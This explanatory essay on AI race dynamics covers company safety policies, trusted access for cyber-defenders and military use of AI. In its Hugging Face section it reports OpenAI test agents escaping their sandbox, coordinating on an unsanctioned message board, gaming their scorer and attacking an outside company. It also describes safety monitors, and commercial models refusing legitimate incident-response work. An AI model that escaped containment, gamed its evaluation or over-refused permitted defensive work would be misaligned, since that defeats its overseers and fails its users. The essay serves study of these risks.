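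Selection against cautious developers doesn't appear to have been strong so far. The three companies with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also among the most capable. This doesn't prove that caution has no competitive disadvantage, because rich companies can afford both good safety teams and fast research, but it suggests that the disadvantage has been small compared with differences in money, chips and talent.

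### Liability, customers and shared research

Most of these models leave out factors that could deter recklessness, such as liability. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that causes a disaster is no worse off than one that merely suffers it. When two teams know neither their own ability nor each other's, with a maximum ability of 1.5 and enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the winner must pay damages worth a fifth of the prize for causing a disaster, solving the model again gives a safety level of about 0.92 and a chance of disaster of about 8%. Damages worth a third of the prize would eliminate the risk.

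That is a surprisingly large effect for moderate damages, but it depends on the company expecting to pay. A court can't collect more than a company owns, and the worst disasters might cost far more than that. It may also be hard to prove which model helped an attacker. Liability should therefore work better for frequent, traceable harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, than for a catastrophe.

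If customers paid for reliability, precautions would slow developers less, because the revenue would buy chips and staff that recover some of the lost speed. If it recovered half, the chance of disaster for two enemies with public abilities would fall from 52% to 30% (last row of the first table). But customers will mostly pay to avoid faults that they can notice. A business can see that an agent made an unauthorised purchase, but it can't easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, and it may not care much if its competitors' models would do the same.

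Safety research can also spread. If a cautious company publishes a cheaper way to test models or block misuse, its rivals can adopt it without paying for the research. That weakens the selection argument, which assumes that only cautious companies bear the cost of safety. A reckless company might well accept a safeguard that delays it by a day, even if it would refuse one that delays it by a month. The warning from Stafford and colleagues still applies, since a partial improvement could encourage companies to release models they would otherwise have held back.

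Racing also leaves less time for research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that safety researchers use current AI systems in their work. If a race halves the time before a more capable system replaces each one, researchers have half as long to use it and will have made less progress when the more dangerous system arrives. Newer systems may be better research assistants, but they are harder to make safe. A leader that slows down alone gains this time only until a close follower reaches the same level, so the benefit depends on the length of the lead and on whether the follower uses the leader's safety research.

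## How companies respond when a competitor tests less

People in the online race were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. OpenAI and Anthropic each said in advance how a careless competitor would affect their own standards, so we can compare those statements with what they have done since.

### Clauses about careless competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that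 a lower standard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses the same problem by letting the company argue that its models pose little marginal risk, meaning that they add little to the danger competitors' models pose anyway.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
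| When it applies | A competitor has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, normally on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and a separate oversight trust if the argument plays a major role |
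| What the company must publish | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's | How it compares with competitors, how that affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to seek regulation |
| Lowest standard allowed | More protective than the competitor | Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do |

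Both clauses cover safeguards and decisions to go ahead, and neither lets a company skip its tests. OpenAI would probably have to do extra testing to show that it was still more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When its safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI doesn't have to announce a lower standard when it does this, so the clause's strict conditions may matter less than they seem to.

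Anthropic's disclosures may come late because it publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It does promise a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter. PC Gamer reports that the company said its rules required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

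Anthropic loosened some details of its policy over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led its teams to test often rather than well. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders, saying that few employees could steal a model and that those few hardly affected the risk. Both changes made the policy easier to meet, but Anthropic gave technical reasons for them and did not mention competitors.

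The revision of February 24, 2026 was different. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the protections required at each level of ability, backed by a commitment to pause. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument, from a company with one of the best safety records in the industry, is close to the fourth premise, that unilateral caution leaves the world less safe. But Anthropic says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

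Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns about slowing down alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The old policy was also about to become more demanding. On February 10, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. A promise to pause places little burden on a company until it is close to having to keep it, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic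 changed the policy to avoid the work.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
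- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The second promise resembles starting Safe and then copying the other player, and it could reassure a competitor that would prefer to be careful. But neither promise applies when the companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

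Summing up outsiders' reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. The question is fair, but the revision did not make Anthropic reckless. Six weeks later, the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release, although no published promise to pause required it to. However, outsiders lost a way to predict when Anthropic would stop and a standard to hold it to if it didn't.

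### Marginal risk, worked through

Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with cyberattacks, and a careful company's safeguards stop 90% of them. The company considers cheaper safeguards that would stop only 50%. The harm from this change depends on what else these people can use. In the table, a second model is just as capable, and everyone tries both. All the numbers are invented.

| What else is available | People who get help if the company stops 90% | If it stops 50% | Added by the change |
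|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| A competitor's model that stops 20%, independently of the company's safeguards | 820 | 900 | 80 |
| A competitor's model that stops 20%, all of whom the company would stop too | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| An open-weight model without safeguards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The careless competitor causes most of the harm in the second and third rows, and the careful company can do little about it. Marginal-risk reasoning is sensible on this point. Expensive safeguards also annoy legitimate users and are hard to justify if they stop nobody.

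But the second row shows how easily a company could get the answer wrong. If the competitor's safeguards catch different people, perhaps because they recognise different kinds of request, the careful company's safeguards still stop some people whom nothing else would. OpenAI would have to know how much the two sets of safeguards overlap before it could say that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the risk. Measuring that overlap is much harder than noticing that a competitor's safeguards are weak.

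The last row roughly matches the situation Ion Stoica had in mind in September 2026, when he argued that restricting American developers achieves little once capable models are free to download. Hall reports that Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, a drawback that a count of attackers doesn't include.

Stoica's argument is strong for abilities that open-weight models already have but weaker for the newest abilities, because the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. During those months, the company's situation matches the first row of the table, where weaker safeguards let through 400 more people. Defenders can also use the time to repair their systems. Running a large model takes equipment and some skill, so safeguards on hosted models may still stop the least capable criminals after open-weight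 models catch up.

The usual objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that standards fall step by step if every company relies on it. OpenAI's clause partly addresses this, because a company that stays more protective than its worst competitor can't become the worst. If every company followed the rule perfectly, standards would fall to just above those of the most careless company and stop there. That level could still be very low, since almost any safeguard would qualify if the comparison were an unprotected open-weight model.

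But companies can't follow the rule perfectly, because they can't see each other's safeguards clearly. Suppose two companies each stop 90% of dangerous requests, but each believes the other stops five points fewer than it does, perhaps because failures get more publicity than successes. They take turns setting their own standard one point above their estimate of the other's. The first drops to 86%, the second to 82%, and after ten turns the standard is 50%. Throughout, each company believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's promises to confirm a competitor's weakness rigorously and to share its evidence are meant to prevent this mistake, but they depend on competitors revealing enough to check.

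Small increases in risk can also add up. If a company treats a 10% increase as too small to matter and measures each increase from the previous level of risk, ten such increases multiply the risk by about 2.6. DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness.

A fixed baseline would help, and Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best models of 2023, so a competitor's careless release in 2026 can't make a dangerous model look harmless by that measure. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. Neither rule forces the company to hold the model back, but both make it harder to hide a danger that grows in small steps.

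### Has competition lowered standards?

Neither company appears to have used its clause. In July 2026, Anthropic still described the situation it fears as a future one. OpenAI would have to announce it if it lowered its requirements, and its main announcements that year were about raising them.

A company can also rewrite its policy, which may be easier than meeting a clause's conditions. Anthropic's February revision is the best-documented case of a careful company weakening a safety commitment because of competitors. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause but kept its tests. The case therefore supports the worry about unilateral slowdowns much more than the claim that competition makes companies test less.

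The evidence about testing itself is weaker. The Decoder points out that OpenAI introduced its clause shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A race to the bottom would produce this pattern, but automation may partly explain the shorter reviews. A record of managers cutting a test short to launch before a competitor would be much stronger evidence.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its own rules without making the change conditional on its competitors doing the same. It began requiring automated monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever their training or evaluation involves reinforcement learning (large-scale trial and error) or tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems to investigate. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't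 establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which is considerable but much less than a fifth of all the company's computing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's own accident therefore seems to have affected its standards more than anything its competitors did. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, again without waiting for anyone else.

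This counts against a simple race to the bottom, in which a company relaxes whenever others do. It also bears on a petition that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories hold that no company can realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI helped word the petition, then slowed down alone that summer. Its two general pauses totaled only about 25 days, so a leading company can evidently pause for a few weeks, but this doesn't refute a claim about lasting slowdowns.

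OpenAI's written rules have changed more slowly than its practice. In 2025 it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It put Astra at that level on September 1, 2026. Four weeks later, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's decision to keep or drop the competitor clause in the rewrite will be a better guide to its intentions than the fact that it hasn't used the clause so far.

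### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also raise standards. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and attracts staff and sometimes customers because of it, which gives competitors a reason to copy it. Competitors can also adopt the company's published safety research.

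Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and expensive, and the petition shows that many of them care about safety. But Amodei has an obvious stake in the theory, since it justifies Anthropic's decision to build the technology it warns about. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be "interested" in a practice without funding it. He also admits that the race to the bottom is real, and that the strategy works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

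The dates give his theory some support. Anthropic published its safety framework on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI (2023) introduced its own on December 18. OpenAI could have responded to Anthropic in those three months, though it may well have been working on its framework already. Later adopters are weaker evidence of imitation, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act, for which OpenAI has a separate framework, also gave companies a reason to write such documents.

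A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to the idea in autumn 2026, and on November 16 OpenAI announced a first group of four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The sequence fits Amodei's theory, but OpenAI may have been responding to the White House, which had called for similar steps across the industry.

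In China, Tencent published outside evaluations of frontier risks in November and DeepSeek published its risk policy in December. The two publications came so close together that a shared cause, such as pressure from the government or foreign customers, seems more likely than one company copying the other.

Anthropic's promise to pause is the hardest case for the theory that companies can lead by example. If the theory held for demanding commitments, competitors' promises should have made it easier for Anthropic to keep its own, but the company dropped the promise after two and a half years and cited competition. OpenAI did adopt something similar. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and in August 2026 the company stopped some of its work on Astra until that work met stricter security rules. The idea of stopping therefore spread further than the history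 of Anthropic's promise suggests, but OpenAI's version includes a clause that allows lower standards if a competitor is careless.

On this evidence, practices that take little development time, such as publishing a framework or admitting outside assessors, spread fairly readily. OpenAI's monitoring will be a better test because it is expensive. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if there is strong evidence that the measure is significantly better than its own and can be adopted at no greater cost. If OpenAI publishes convincing results and Anthropic or Google then spends a similar amount on computing without being legally required to, that would be much better evidence for Amodei's theory than what recruits say when they turn down a job.

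## Safeguards that restrict cyber-defenders and armed forces

Safeguards that stop criminals can also stop the people who defend against them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's security team asked commercial American models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work, so the team used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but it is not evidence about the burden of evaluation.

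### How OpenAI's models broke in

In the test, called ExploitGym, AI agents have to exploit software flaws and retrieve data that proves they succeeded. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI reduced their refusals and ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

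Several models took part. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. Most of the rest came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that one agent had set up an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used it, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

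The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours they could generate the right flags without solving anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had initially said that the models were after solutions instead. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on a check on how the agents got the flags, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

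The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Their account is still the best available evidence of how the agents under investigation behaved. Their remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's security was adequate.

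Hugging Face dates the attack from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI's report says it began on July 8, according to Fortune (2026), presumably because it counts more of the early activity. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

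### What the refusals cost

After a security incident, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work, which involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) later identified the models that had refused "a large part of that work" as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

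The refusals therefore delayed Hugging Face, but probably not by much, because it had a capable substitute and the equipment to run it. A small company without that equipment could have been unable to continue. Investigators and attackers handle the same material, so a filter based only on the material will block both.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as writing that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." He was right about this case. He also argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. This marginal-risk argument works well for reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 could evidently do, but less well for finding and exploiting new flaws.

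Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, telling Forlini that relying on closed models during an attack is dangerous because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the user's account. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the worry about being locked out during an emergency is reasonable. His company's own disclosure was more moderate, saying the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves.

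The attackers had fewer restrictions than the defenders, as critics of safeguards often warn. But OpenAI had itself removed the attackers' restrictions for a test, so looser safeguards on public models would have made no difference to the attack. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' activity as unsafe. The lack of safeguards therefore helped to cause the incident, although safeguards also slowed the investigation.

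Refusals are also separate from evaluation. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked Hugging Face's requests however long Anthropic had tested Fable. The only slowdown in research in this case came afterwards, when OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity" in order to contain its models properly.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It planned to narrow them after launch. Another few weeks of testing against real security work might have let it narrow them beforehand and spared defenders some refusals. A company under pressure to release early can save time by using cruder filters, but defenders may then have more of their harmless requests refused.

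Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but an average like this can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose, hypothetically, that Fable handles 100,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are investigations of cyberattacks. If the safeguards interrupt 900 of the investigations and 3,000 other sessions, the overall rate is only 3.9%, yet investigators lose the model in 90% of their sessions. A developer could show much more clearly how its safeguards hinder security professionals by publishing their rate separately.

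### Trusted access

AI companies' main answer to this problem is trusted access, giving vetted organisations early or less restricted use of a model. The same request can be harmless from a hospital's security team and dangerous from a stranger, so the developer checks who is asking as well as what they are asking for.

Anthropic launched the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026. Its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic limited access to the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*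 (2026).

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The slow part was now checking, disclosing and repairing them. This limits the benefit of wider access, because an organisation that can't keep up with known flaws gains little from a tool that finds more. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

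Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Glasswing began. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but adds safeguards for general use. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Approved defenders get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. This fallback is better for users than a flat refusal, but it didn't solve Hugging Face's problem because Opus also refused much of the work.

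Fable's release also didn't end the defenders' head start, as long as its safeguards held. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Later in June, after reports of a jailbreak, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access before restoring it. So the government acted because it feared the safeguards were too weak, a month before Sacks complained that they were too strict.

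OpenAI began its own, broader programme in February 2026. In April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offering the most thoroughly vetted a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its programme relies more on identity checks than Glasswing did, and less on selecting important organisations. Identity checks reach more defenders, but they also make it easier for a criminal with a clean record or a stolen identity to get in.

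Anthropic and OpenAI now sort defenders into tiers. The table combines Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October, with OpenAI's current rules.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious code, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Excludes offensive testing |
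| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 users, with US government involvement in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious code, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
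| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research | Organisations | Separate approval for the strongest cyber model |

Hugging Face's work would now fall within the lowest tier at either company, and OpenAI gave it trusted access after the breach. But a defender needs to join before an attack, because a company that applies after discovering a break-in will probably lose the most important hours of its response. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about five days. Applicants also have to verify their identity and meet security requirements, such as replacing, every seven days, the keys their software uses to access the model.

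Trusted access doesn't solve every problem that led Hugging Face to run its own model, either. The team kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. This is sensible in case an approved user turns out to be a criminal, but some victims of an attack won't want to send their passwords to another company.

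### Who is left out

Academic researchers have a harder time getting access. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge computer scientist, told Hall that some providers offer special access for defensive research but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Anthropic's rules may be one reason, because individuals can't apply for Red Team Access and the evidence the company asks for, such as proof of a corporate security programme or a record of testing for clients, suits firms and government teams better than a university laboratory.

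Defenders need to know about attacks before criminals use them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that an attacker who knows medical devices or industrial control systems could combine that knowledge with Mythos's reasoning to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers wouldn't know to look for. It recommends structured access for academics and specialists because fifty well-chosen companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community.

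Small organisations are also at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for access in the two months after Mythos Preview appeared, and describes the two companies as a new centre of power in the industry. A security firm with early access can build products that its competitors can't match. Lobbying is easier for a large bank than for a rural hospital, though the hospital may need access more.

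Both companies have tried to reach such organisations through the security firms they already use. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) concedes that too many defenders still lack access to frontier models and announces partners that can use them on customers' behalf. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which customers receive results such as a list of suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions. An attacker would find it hard to turn such a product into a hacking tool, but researchers would find it nearly as restrictive because they often need to ask questions that no product is designed to answer.

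Defenders who can't get access can still use an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, or one that other users have modified to refuse fewer requests. Strict safeguards on American models therefore push some legitimate customers towards Chinese ones. The American companies lose business and nobody becomes safer, so these companies have good reason to make the lowest access tier quick and easy to join.

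### Speed and testing in the American military

Armed forces make the argument about adversaries most directly. In the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". He wanted the department to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the processes that can delay new technology, and he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.

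Hegseth's comparison of the two risks is plausible for office work, where a mistake in a summary usually wastes a few minutes, but much harder to accept for a system that helps choose targets. Alignment also matters to commanders in practice, because a badly aligned agent may exceed its orders or misreport what it has done. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind, which would be worse in a military headquarters than in an office.

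Autonomous weapons have stricter rules. Directive 3000.09, which the department updated in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also be tested realistically against adversaries who try to interfere with them, and testers must check a weapon again if its software changes, including through machine learning. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

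The directive covers weapons, so a language model that sorts intelligence and suggests targets can fall outside it as long as a person decides whether to fire. Applying the rules also takes staff, and in May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing by about half, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The military services still run their own tests, but fewer independent officials check them.

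Armed forces can kill people on their own side when they haven't properly tested how crews and automation work together. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. Engineers had tested the Patriot for years, but not enough in skies crowded with friendly aircraft. The case supports realistic testing much more than longer testing.

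### What China's armed forces buy and test

American commanders have more reason to worry about delay if China's armed forces use AI without testing it, but there is little public evidence that they do. Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In those articles, Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and whether officers could trust the systems. Their complaints suggest that testing was inadequate, but also that people inside the system saw this as a military weakness. Experts who want bigger budgets may exaggerate such problems.

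The Chinese military also has testing regulations, which took effect in 2022 and call for equipment to be tested in conditions close to combat. They apply to military equipment as a whole, so they are weak evidence about language models, and outsiders can't see how closely the armed forces follow them.

More is public about what China's military buys. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many contracts went to newer private firms. The notices leave out secret purchases, and a contract for an AI system doesn't show how anyone tested it.

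Chinese military researchers can also use foreign models without a supplier's permission. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama to answer questions about military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. A supplier's limits restrict customers that depend on its servers or respect its contracts. The asymmetry American officers complain about is therefore real, but it concerns permission to use a model, not the time needed to test one.

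### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously used for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

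Two courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations, which rest on different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

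The military has a serious case against restrictions like Anthropic's. An officer can't plan an operation around software that may refuse an instruction halfway through. Elected governments and the law determine what armed forces may do, and company executives have no comparable authority. A supplier that hosts or updates a model could also, by mistake or on purpose, change its behavior at a critical moment. An adversary that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids these problems.

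However, most of these points are about a supplier that can interfere during an operation. They are weaker arguments against limits in a contract, which officials can read beforehand and reject by choosing another company. The Pentagon had alternatives, since OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks at the height of the dispute with Anthropic. Refusing to buy from a supplier is also much milder than designating it a security risk. If the Pentagon's main concern is unexpected updates, it can insist on a fixed copy of the model under its own control, which it would then have to test itself.

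Limits on how a model may be used would not make testing faster or slower. A model can pass every test and still come with strict limits, or come with no limits and hardly any testing. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons does link limits to testing, because Dario Amodei argued in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Good results from realistic tests would answer that objection, but not an objection to mass surveillance, which might trouble people more if the model did it well.

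*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, though he says less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too. A military that deploys large groups of agents would want to know whether they stay within their orders. That could depend on how the agents behave together, which tests of a single agent may miss.

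### The strike on a school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Palantir,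 Anthropic and the Pentagon all have reasons to play down their roles, and unnamed officials may have reasons to blame AI.

If outdated intelligence was the main cause, testing the language model alone would probably have missed the problem, because a model can reason correctly from a record that still lists a school as a military building. Testers would have had to examine the whole system, including how old its data was and whether it warned its users. If officers ignored warnings, the failure was in command, and better software might not have helped.

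Testers can check for over-reliance on AI in advance. They could give officers a realistic stream of suggested targets, include some that are wrong, and measure how many of the wrong ones the officers catch as the pace rises. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams would have worked at once, so people may have spent longer than that on each target, but a human check that works at ten targets a day may still fail at a thousand. If 1% of the records behind those thousand targets were out of date and nobody noticed, the system would produce ten mistaken strikes in a day.

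Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans might not have prevented the strike. The strike did not involve such surveillance, and if a person made the final decision, as Amodei says, it did not involve a fully autonomous weapon either. Whichever side won the dispute over Claude's contract, officers would have needed current intelligence and a reliable way to check it.

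## Voluntary government review and shared industry standards

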